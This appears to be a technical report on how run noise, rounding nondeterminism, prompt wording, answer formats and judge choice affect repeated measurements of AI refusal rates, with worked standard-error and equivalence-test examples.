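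The SEM is more stable than r, but it can vary too. Weir cites a textbook that calls it a fixed characteristic of a measure, whereas Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, argues that it depends on the sample and the circumstances. Blampied's view fits refusal rates better, since run noise is much smaller at 99% than at 90%. Blampied also describes a dispute over which reliability coefficient belongs in the formula. Many researchers use internal consistency, which measures how well a test's items agree with each other, because they can calculate it from one session. One session can't show how scores vary between days, so an SEM based on internal consistency is unsuitable for detecting drift.

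Hopkins estimates that a reasonably precise reliability study needs about 50 participants and at least three trials. Few safety teams have 50 models, but Hopkins notes that many retests of a few participants can also work.

### Comparing answers to the same items

Testers who kept the model's answer to every item can usually detect smaller changes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise in a model's score, *prediction noise*, which this report calls run noise, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions.

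If two models answer the same questions, both lose points on the hard ones. The variance of the difference between their scores on a question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the same questions are hard for both models. An *unpaired* comparison ignores it and treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. A *paired* comparison takes the difference on each question, then calculates the standard error of the average difference.

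Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of its score is about 4 points. An unpaired comparison of two such models has a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 6 points, and a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing helps, and so does averaging many answers to each problem:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
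|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing reduces only data noise, and averaging reduces only prediction noise. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, mainly in coding and mathematics. There may be less prediction noise on a safety test where a model nearly always refuses.

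For a refusal test with one run per item, the calculation needs only two counts. Suppose that, of 200 items, the model refused 10 in March but not in June and 4 in June but not in March. The other 186 had the same result both times, and the score fell from 94% to 91%. The paired standard error is

√(10 + 4 − (10 − 4)²/200) / 200 = 0.019

or 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 points for an unpaired comparison. The drop is 1.6 standard errors. Pairing has made the evidence stronger, but it is still short of the usual 1.96.

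This standard error leaves out occasion variance, so a paired comparison cannot distinguish a temporary state of the service from drift. Adding the occasion variance of 0.0001 from the invented test raises the standard error of the 94-to-91 difference from 1.9 to 2.3 points. Even with unlimited runs on each date, the occasion and item×occasion effects would leave a variance of 0.0001 + 0.004/200 = 0.00012 in each date's score, or a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The minimum detectable change between two dates would be about 3 points. Wang's 2–4 points are for models tested under the same conditions, so developers should not expect that precision from single tests months apart.

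#### When the same items remove item-sampling error

Reusing the same items cancels the effect of drawing an easy or hard set. Some item-sampling error may remain, depending on whether the testers treat the items as fixed or random.

When the items are fixed, meaning the claim covers only these 200, the choice of items adds no uncertainty. Wang compares this to a driving test with published questions, where only those questions matter. If the 14 reversals were not due to chance, and the model would give the same kinds of answer in every run, then its score on these items has dropped by exactly three points.

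When the claim covers harmful requests in general, the items are treated as random and the error remains, because another set might have contained more or fewer of the requests whose treatment changed. The standard error is still 1.9 points even though the answers do not vary between runs, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −6.6 to +0.6 points. The standard error would be zero only if the update had changed every item by the same amount. Reducing it requires more items, because repeated runs would give the same answers. The calculation treats the 200 items as a random sample of harmful requests, an optimistic assumption for most safety tests.

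### Items that belong together

Many safety tests contain several versions of the same request, such as different wordings or translations. If an update makes a model comply with one version, it will often make the model comply with the others, so five versions provide less information than five unrelated requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered* standard errors for such tests. To the usual squared standard error, the method adds a term for every pair of related items:

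SE²clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (si − s̄)(sj − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster. For a paired comparison, si is the change in the score on item i and s̄ is the average change. If items in a cluster tend to change together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three tests, none of them about safety. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where the clusters are translations of the same mathematics problem, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the correction varies this much between tests, testers have to calculate it from their own data.

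If the 200 requests were 40 scenarios in five wordings each, and the changes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be √(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 times as large. It would rise from 1.9 points to 3.2, so the three-point drop would be less than one standard error.

Repeated runs form clusters too. Ten answers to each of 200 items are not 2,000 independent observations, and Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that treating them that way exaggerates significance. The simplest remedy is to average the ten answers to each item and compare the 200 averages. Lin also advises reporting the number of clusters and using corrected methods when there are few, because the usual clustered standard errors are unreliable in that case.

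### Showing that a change is small

A drop of 1.6 standard errors is not statistically significant, but the model may still have changed. With few enough items, even large changes would usually not be significant. To claim that an update did no harm, a developer needs an *equivalence test*, which starts from the assumption that the scores differ by more than a chosen margin. The developer then checks whether the data rule this out.

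The usual method is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a drop as large as the margin, and the other does the same for a rise. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. For the drop from 94% to 91%, the paired standard error of 1.9 points gives a 90% interval of −6.1 to +0.1 points. The developer can rule out a drop of more than 6.1 points, but cannot show either that the score changed or that it stayed within five points of where it was.

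A change can also be significant but still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points to compare models' results in the two languages. A paired test found significant differences for four models, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, and the equivalence test succeeded for all four. Ten points may be a sensible margin for puzzles, but on a refusal test it would allow a model to fall from 94% to almost 84%.

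Testers should choose the margin before they see the results, based on which changes would matter. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set it at five points because the groups of models it compared were 30 to 48 points apart, and repeated the analysis with three and seven points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculated its margins from the data afterwards, so it describes them only as limits on how large an effect could be. For refusal rates, the margin also has to depend on the starting score, because a two-point drop from 90% raises the number of harmful answers by a fifth, while the same drop from 99% triples it.

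Narrow margins require many items. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked at language models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run, and at the common claim that these perform as well as the originals. None of the 16 published claims that Singh audited had stated a margin in advance. Singh gives the required number of items as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

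where m is the margin and d is the share of items on which the two models differ. In 1,707 comparisons on capability benchmarks, d was typically 12%, so a margin of two points would take 1,855 items. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

If the models are truly equal, these figures give about a 60% chance of success, not the 80% Singh describes, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which raises the typical requirement to about 2,570 items. A 200-item refusal test is far too small to support a claim of "no change larger than two points" unless the answers hardly differ between dates.

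### Retesting after an alarming score

Testers often repeat an evaluation because its result was alarming. The second score will then tend to be better, even if nobody has done anything to the model. A very low score usually combines a model that is somewhat worse than average with bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur to the same extent. This is *regression to the mean*. Jacobson and Truax and Weir both give the formula for the expected true score:

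expected true score = mean + r × (observed score − mean)

Suppose both groups of models have a mean of 90%, and one model in each group scores two standard deviations below it. In the group with an SD of 8 points and an r of 0.90, that model scores 74% and has an expected true score of 75.6%, so the alarm is justified. In the group with an SD of 3 points and an r of 0.29, the model scores 84% and has an expected true score of 88.3%, so most of its apparent problem will probably disappear on a retest.

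A team tracking a single model compares its score with its own earlier scores. If an unchanged model takes the invented 200-item test on ten dates, its lowest score will on average be about three points below its long-run score. A team that waits for such a low score, patches the model and tests it again will usually see an improvement, even if the patch did nothing. Testing on more dates makes such low scores more common, a problem covered in a later section.

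The same effect can look like drift. If a developer tests several candidate versions and releases the one with the highest refusal rate, chance probably raised that version's score, and its first score after release will tend to be lower.

To estimate how the model behaves now, testers should use only the retest, because including the low score that prompted it would bias the estimate downward. But a normal retest score does not prove that the first score was low by chance. The service may have had a temporary fault that has since ended, and stored answers or server logs from the first date may be the only evidence of it. If the developer patched the model between the two tests, testers should rerun the unpatched version on the same day as the patched one. If both score about 94%, the patch probably did not cause the recovery.

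## Differences between runs on the same occasion

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same item within minutes. One cause is that the software is normally set to pick words partly at random. If testers switch this off, small rounding errors in the server's arithmetic can still change an answer.

### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and the software turns these logits into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula:

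probability of token i = exp(yi/T) / Σj exp(yj/T)

Here yi is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a model can begin its answer to a borderline request in only two ways, with "Sorry" (logit 2) or "Sure" (logit 0). It begins with "Sorry" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5, and 99.9% at 0.3. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

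The model calculates each new set of logits from everything written so far. An answer that begins with "Sure" is much more likely to go on to help, so one random choice at the start can determine whether the model refuses.

Testers cannot always choose the temperature. GPT-5 does not let users set it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.7.

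### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different answers across runs, although in theory it should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces these differences to rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits. If they stored three, 1230 + 23.4 would come to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1.

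On a shared server, the order can change from one minute to the next:

1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.
2. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work among the processor's cores. In a large batch, each core can add up whole rows of numbers by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split one row among several cores and then combine their partial sums.
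3. Each way of splitting a row adds the numbers in a different order, so the logits come out slightly different.
4. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, this can change which of them has the higher logit. From that token on, the answers diverge.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more common explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, which is that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and calls it incomplete. A processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time, and the same batch of requests would always produce the same answers. But individual users can't reproduce a batch because they don't control what other people send.

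To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

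These kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Testers who run an open model themselves can turn this mode on, but the provider of a commercial service decides whether to use it.

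### How far scores move at temperature zero

Different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different score, since most of the 80 texts about Feynman may have said much the same thing. The largest measured differences in scores between runs come from tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rather than safety. Atil and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and three open models, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed by as much as 15 points. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on only half of the 100 college mathematics questions, and on none of them was its wording identical in all ten.

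The paper also reports gaps of up to about 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. A question counts as correct for the best possible figure if any of the ten runs got it right, and for the worst possible figure only if all ten did. The gaps are easy to misread because neither figure is the score of an actual run. When Atil and colleagues ran one of the open models on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, its answers did not vary, which fits the explanation that batching causes the variation.

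Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, the standard deviation was zero. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so there are many points at which two tokens can be nearly tied and a small numerical difference can change the rest of the answer. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

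The 9 points correspond to fewer than three problems, because this test has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point. Testers who rerun an evaluation within minutes would usually get the same type of processor, so part of this variation is more likely to appear between days.

Rounding seems to matter mainly when nothing else is random. Yuan and colleagues argue that it also makes scores less reproducible when the temperature is above zero, but their evidence for this is weaker. The same model's average over 16 random runs of the AIME problems had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with BF16 and 1.2 points with FP32. Random sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points if the variance between runs averaged 0.12 per problem, which is plausible. With 64 runs, the average varied less with BF16 than with FP32.

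Most of these models are older or smaller, and newer ones differ widely. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each of its test prompts ten times at temperature zero and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### How often refusals change

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching alone can turn a refusal into compliance. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at temperature zero in batches of different sizes. Automatic scoring found a changed label for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the prompts about knowledge and reasoning. However, a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was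 about 0.16%, or one in 600.

In a larger test of 15 models, each model's rate was between zero and 2.39%. Those figures rely on automatic scoring, so they are probably too high as well. Of the 240 changes, 159 were from compliance to refusal and 81 were in the other direction, so they partly cancelled out in the average. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the prompts that had seemed to change in the first test, and 22 changed again with standard kernels but none with batch-invariant kernels. For small models like these, batching can change individual refusals but would barely change the score of a 200-item test.

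Random sampling has a much larger effect. The October 2026 revision of Larsen's study, which tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, separates the effect of the seed from that of the temperature. At each temperature, every model answered each prompt five times, with a different seed each time, and a judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed at least once across the five answers.

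| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Larsen's *stability index* is the share of answers to a prompt that have the most common label for that prompt. The average index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. An index of 0.942 means two answers to the same prompt disagree roughly 10% of the time. With only two labels, the run variance is half that disagreement rate, or about 0.05, which matches the value in the invented 200-item test.

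Some of this noise comes from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature zero. For nine of those prompts, the judge labeled the identical answers differently. If its labels varied as often on the other prompts, the judge would account for about 50 of Qwen's 81 changes at temperature zero. It labeled identical answers from Llama 3.1 differently in only one case out of 643.

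For Llama 3.1, Larsen also compared single answers with the majority verdict of many. They agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 90.3% at temperature 1, and 92.5% when answers from all temperatures were pooled. To label individual prompts correctly, Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. An overall score may need fewer runs because mistakes on different prompts partly cancel out. A later section covers how many. All four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may be more consistent.

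### A few items produce most of the noise

Stability varied widely with the topic of the prompt. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of Llama 3.1's 20 answers, across all seeds and temperatures, had the same label. Overall, 14% of prompts were unstable, but the rate was 89% for the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted text and zero for the 15 about self-harm. Llama 3.1's training was probably clearer about self-harm than about whether it may reproduce a song or a page of a novel.

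Such borderline prompts matter so much because run variance, p(1 − p), is about 25 times as large for an item that the model refuses half the time as for one that it refuses 99% of the time. Suppose a test has 20 items at 50% and 180 at 99%. The 20 borderline items make up a tenth of the test but produce 74% of its run variance. If an unchanged model takes this test twice, about 14 labels will change, ten of them on borderline items. Testers who read the changed items to find out what an update did would mostly be reading random variation.

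Deleting these items to get a steadier score would be a mistake, because they also respond most to a real change. In the earlier example, where an update lowered every item's log-odds of refusal by 0.5, an item with a 50% refusal rate moved almost four times as much as one at 99%, even after dividing each change by the item's noise.

### A hundred answers to each prompt

Broadwater (2026) used many more runs in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. Broadwater chose 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B answered each prompt at temperature zero, first three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times.

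GPT-OSS and Gemma looked almost equally safe with three runs, scoring 0.989 and 0.978, but with 100 runs GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs hides large differences between models.

More runs cannot explain most of this contrast. The average of three runs is less precise than the average of 100, but it is not systematically higher. The benchmark score also gave half credit to answers that avoided the request without clearly refusing, while the failure rate counted them as complete failures. If the benchmark's scoring is applied to the 100-run labels, GPT-OSS gets 0.924 and Gemma 0.876. Gemma's score is still ten points lower than with three runs, and chance would typically account for two points at most. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater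 reports that after only three runs the failure rates were 7% to 11% for three models and 31.9% for the fourth, so the failures were visible without deep sampling. Broadwater also warns that the benchmark score and the failure rate are not directly equivalent.

How much more often Gemma failed than GPT-OSS depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 4.2 times as often if only harmful answers count, and 11.4 times as often if answers without a clear refusal count too. If incoherent answers also count, the ratio drops to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced many of them and Gemma almost none.

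Running each prompt many times helps testers find rare failures. If a model fails a prompt 1% of the time, it will pass all of three runs 97% of the time, but all of 100 runs only 37% of the time. The share of prompts with no failures therefore falls as the number of runs rises, even if the model stays the same, so testers should compare that share only between tests with the same number of runs per prompt.

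#### Why 9,000 answers are not 9,000 prompts

Each model gave 9,000 answers at temperature zero in the larger test. If these were independent, the standard error of Gemma's failure rate would be 0.4 percentage points. But repeated answers to the same prompt form a cluster. If Gemma always failed on some prompts and never on the others, the effective sample size would be 90, the number of prompts, and the standard error would be 4.2 points. The true standard error lies between these two values, probably closer to 4.2, because the companion paper found that a small group of prompts caused most of the failures.

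Broadwater correctly used a bootstrap over prompts to calculate confidence intervals. This method repeatedly draws 90 prompts at random from the original 90, allowing repeats, and recalculates the failure rate each time. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on the choice of prompts. The 100 runs are more useful to testers who follow one model on the same 90 prompts over time, because the differences between prompts then cancel out.

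Broadwater also projects about 19,500 failures for every 100,000 queries to Gemma. That figure would apply to queries like the 90 test prompts, but most people rarely ask about weapons or fraud, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

### What a fixed seed and temperature zero hide

Testers often fix the random seed so that they can reproduce a result. The software then draws the same random numbers each time, so an unchanged model on an unchanged server should give the same answers. This helps them find bugs but does not make the score more accurate. If a model refuses each of 40 borderline items half the time, one seed might produce 23 refusals and another 17, a difference of three percentage points on a 200-item test. Testers who always use the first seed will get 23 every time, even though 17 was just as likely.

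A fixed seed hides sampling noise when testers rerun one version, but the noise returns when they compare two versions. Even a small update changes some token probabilities, and once one token differs, the remaining random numbers apply to a different text. The two versions' answers to borderline items then differ almost as if the testers had used two seeds. A team that had found no variation when rerunning the old version with a fixed seed would mistake the whole difference for drift.

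Temperature zero causes a different problem, because it turns every probability into 0 or 1. Suppose the first word decides whether the model refuses, and an update lowers the chance of refusal on ten items from 51% to 49%. At temperature 1, the expected score on a 200-item test falls by 0.1 points. At temperature zero, all ten items switch from refusal to compliance and the score falls by five points. Temperature zero can also hide a large change. If the chance of refusal falls from 99% to 60%, the model still refuses every time at temperature zero, while users at temperature 1 get a harmful answer 40% of the time.

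A low temperature is not always safer. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at temperature zero and 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' failure rates hardly changed. Testers who want to know what users will experience should therefore use the temperature that users get. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars when resources allow, and 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

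## Differences caused by prompts, answer formats and judges

Run noise appears even when testers change nothing. Testers can add further differences between dates by rewriting a prompt template, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, or replacing the judge. Averaging over more runs does not remove these differences, because all the runs on a given date use the same template, question format and judge.

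### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose testers give a model the same items in March and June. Apart from run noise, the difference between the two scores is

June − March = change in behavior + (June prompt effect − March prompt effect) + (June judge effect − March judge effect)

A prompt or judge effect is how much that prompt or judge raises or lowers the average score on these items. If the testers use the same prompt and judge on both dates, both brackets are zero. A judge that is five points too strict lowers both scores by five points, so the difference between them is still correct. If the testers replace the judge, the second bracket is added to the difference and looks like drift.

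Testers do not always know that their judge has changed. Many use a commercial language model as the judge, and the provider can update it, as can happen with the model under test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the example of MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions with GPT-4 as the judge. The benchmark's code does not specify a version of GPT-4, so the name has referred to different models over time.

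The cancellation is exact only if the judge shifts every score by the same amount. A judge that mislabels some answers also makes real changes look smaller. The cheaper judge in this report's first example labeled 4% of refusals as compliance and 10% of compliant answers as refusals. If the true refusal rate falls by three points, the rate measured by that judge falls by 3 × (1 − 0.04 − 0.10), or about 2.6 points.

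### How much safety judges disagree

Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories, and collected answers from four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Removing three refusals left 141 answers. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then labeled every answer safe or unsafe. Each judge labeled each answer eight times under every combination of five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, which produced 50,760 labels in total.

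All these variations concern the judges. The tested models answered each prompt only once, so the results do not show how much their answers vary between runs or templates. Messing calls each of the 141 stored answers an item.

About 94% of the labels were "safe". The interaction between answers and judges was the largest variance component, at 43.9% of the total. This means two judges could pass nearly the same share of answers but fail different ones. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5% of the variance. The table compares two ways of calculating these percentages. Its first figure is 44.2% rather than 43.9% because that calculation leaves out the average differences between judges and between temperatures.

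| Source of variance | Linear model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer × judge | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Repeated labels | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Answers within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Answer × wording of instructions | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The linear model measures variance in probabilities and the logistic model in log-odds, where differences near 0% and 100% count for much more. The logistic model fixes the noise variance between repeated labels at π²/3, or about 3.3. If this is 1.8% of the total variance, the answer×judge component has a standard deviation of more than 12 log-odds, so a judge that labels an answer repeatedly almost always gives it the same label, even when another judge disagrees.

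The shares also depend on the safe rate. At a safe rate of 94%, most answers get a unanimous verdict, and the interaction comes from the few that do not. Messing warns against applying the shares to tests with other safe rates.

Messing had nine judges label 24 answers to find out whether the weaker judges caused the disagreement. The interaction accounted for 24% of the variance among the original three judges, 28% among three open-weight models, and 61% among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Evidently, more capable judges do not always agree more. But the 61% is only a rough figure, because one or two contested cases can change the result in a set of 24 answers, and the share for the original three judges was 44% on the larger set but 24% on this one.

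For a repeated test, the absolute size of the answer×judge component matters more than its share of the variance. At a safe rate of 94%, the total variance of a label is about 0.055, so this component is about 0.024. If testers replace one judge with another that is equally strict on average, the score on the same 200 answers will typically move by √(2 × 0.024/200) = 0.015, or 1.5 points.

The usual confidence interval leaves out this kind of error. Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of judge, instructions and temperature as a separate evaluation and calculated its 95% interval from the variation between answers alone. Only 80% of these intervals contained the average over all combinations, compared with 93% when Messing included the other sources of variation.

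All 45 evaluations used the same 141 answers, so an unlucky choice of items cannot explain the misses. When the overall average is 94%, an interval of this kind misses that average if the score is roughly three points too high or five points too low. Differences in how the judges labeled the answers were the only reason about nine of the 45 evaluations were that far off. Judge noise can be much smaller, as in Kaplan's drift study, which a later section describes.

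### Why more items do not correct a strict judge

Disagreements about individual answers partly cancel out over a long test, but a general tendency to be strict or lenient does not. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show this with a formula for the variance of a benchmark score. With n questions, m answers to each, and K judges drawn at random from a pool of P, it is

Var(score) = σ²question/n + σ²run/(n·m) + σ²rest/(n·m·K) + (σ²judge/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

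The first three terms shrink as the number of questions, n, grows, but the last term, for judge bias, does not depend on n. With a single judge it equals σ²judge, and it reaches zero only when every judge in the pool takes part.

Zhu and colleagues estimated these terms on MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality, not safety. Three models answered each of the 80 questions ten times, and five judges scored every answer from 1 to 10. For the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judge bias contributed a standard deviation of 0.97 points to a score from one randomly chosen judge, and everything else contributed 0.20 points. Using ten times as many questions would reduce the 0.20 to 0.06 but would not change the 0.97.

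Changing the judge can raise one model's score and lower another's. Qwen's answers scored 8.02 when Qwen was the judge and 6.10 when GPT-5.2 was, while GPT-5.2's answers rose from 7.91 to 8.67 with the same change. As a result, Qwen ranked first when it was the judge and last when GPT-5.2 was. Each model rated its own answers higher than the other model did, so testers should avoid using a model to judge a new version of itself.

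Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. The first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and after the fifth the cycle starts again. Every judge scores the same number of answers, so the strict and lenient ones offset each other, and each answer still needs only one label. Having all five judges score every answer would also cancel the bias, but it would take five times as many labels. Picking a judge at random for each answer takes the same number of labels as rotation but leaves some imbalance. With five answers per question, rotation had about 30% to 35% less variance than random picking.

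Rotation cannot correct an error that all the judges share. The method defines each judge's bias as its distance from the pool's average, so the biases always add up to zero. If all five judges are too lenient about medical advice, the rotated score is too lenient as well.

In a repeated test, each item should keep the same judge on every date. The judges' disagreements about particular answers then largely cancel when testers compare March with June, as long as the answers themselves are similar. Rotating judges across items also reduces the effect of a silent update to one of them. If one of five judges becomes five points stricter, the overall score falls by only one point, and testers can find the cause by comparing the judges' separate scores. But using five commercial judges instead of one also makes such an update more likely.

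### Judges influenced by irrelevant wording

Even if the judge stays the same, it can make different mistakes when a model's style changes. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 language models which of two answers to a safety-related prompt was safer. In one experiment, the two answers were identical except that one began with an added line apologizing and declining to respond. Any harmful content still followed that line, so the right verdict was a tie.

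GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology more often than the one without it, by a margin of 97 percentage points. The margin was 83 points for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R chose the version without the apology more often, by 49 points, and the apology made little difference to Command R Plus's choices.

In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, the judges compared answers from two models, and the researchers added the apology to all the answers from one of them. This shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the two answers shifted it by up to 29 points, whereas making answers longer without changing their meaning had little effect. Judges that agreed more with human raters were not reliably better at ignoring such features. Panels of judges were less sensitive to them, but even the best panel reacted.

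These judges date from 2023 and 2024 and compared pairs of answers, while most safety tests label one answer at a time. Newer judges may be harder to mislead. But the problem matters for drift because using the same judge each time does not remove it. If an update in June makes a model apologize before it complies, the judge may pass answers that it would have failed in March. The measured refusal rate would then rise even though the model is just as harmful.

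To check for this, testers can delete the opening apologies from copies of the answers and have the judge label them again. They can also ask people to read a sample from both dates without knowing which date each answer came from. The most useful answers to read are those on which the judges disagree. Messing compared language-model judges with nine human raters on 50 answers about political institutions, a task unrelated to safety. The judges always matched the human majority on the third of the answers where their labels varied least, but only 55% of the time on the third where their labels varied most.

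### Prompts and answer formats

In a second experiment, Messing measured how models respond to changes in their own prompts, which the safety data do not show. Three models answered 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with five wordings of the prompt. The average effect of the wording accounted for 0.5% of the variance, which Messing describes as negligible. Differences between models in how they reacted to the wording accounted for another 1.5%.

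Even such small shares matter for repeated testing. They are shares of the variance of a single answer. Most of that variance averages out over 200 questions, but the effect of the wording on the whole test does not. The total variance was 0.144, so 2% of it is 0.0029, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.054. A new wording would therefore typically put a model's score about five points above or below its average over all wordings. This is a rough figure from five wordings, and one model probably accounts for most of it, since Messing reports that the effects were small for the other two.

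Changing the answer format can have larger effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four benchmarks. In a separate experiment comparing formats, five of the models answered the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, for a total of 4,400 answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
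| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI (not safety) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| General knowledge (MMLU, not safety) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, and a language model judged the open-ended answers. The differences therefore combine the effects of format and scoring, and Gringras does not interpret them as differences in the models' actual safety. A tester who changed the format between March and June would mix the same two effects.

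The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended sycophancy scores varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% with multiple choice and 60.0% with open-ended questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% and 75.0%. GPT-5.2 had the best score in the first format and Opus in the second. Testers who change the format therefore cannot make old scores comparable by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

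#### When a scaffold changes the format

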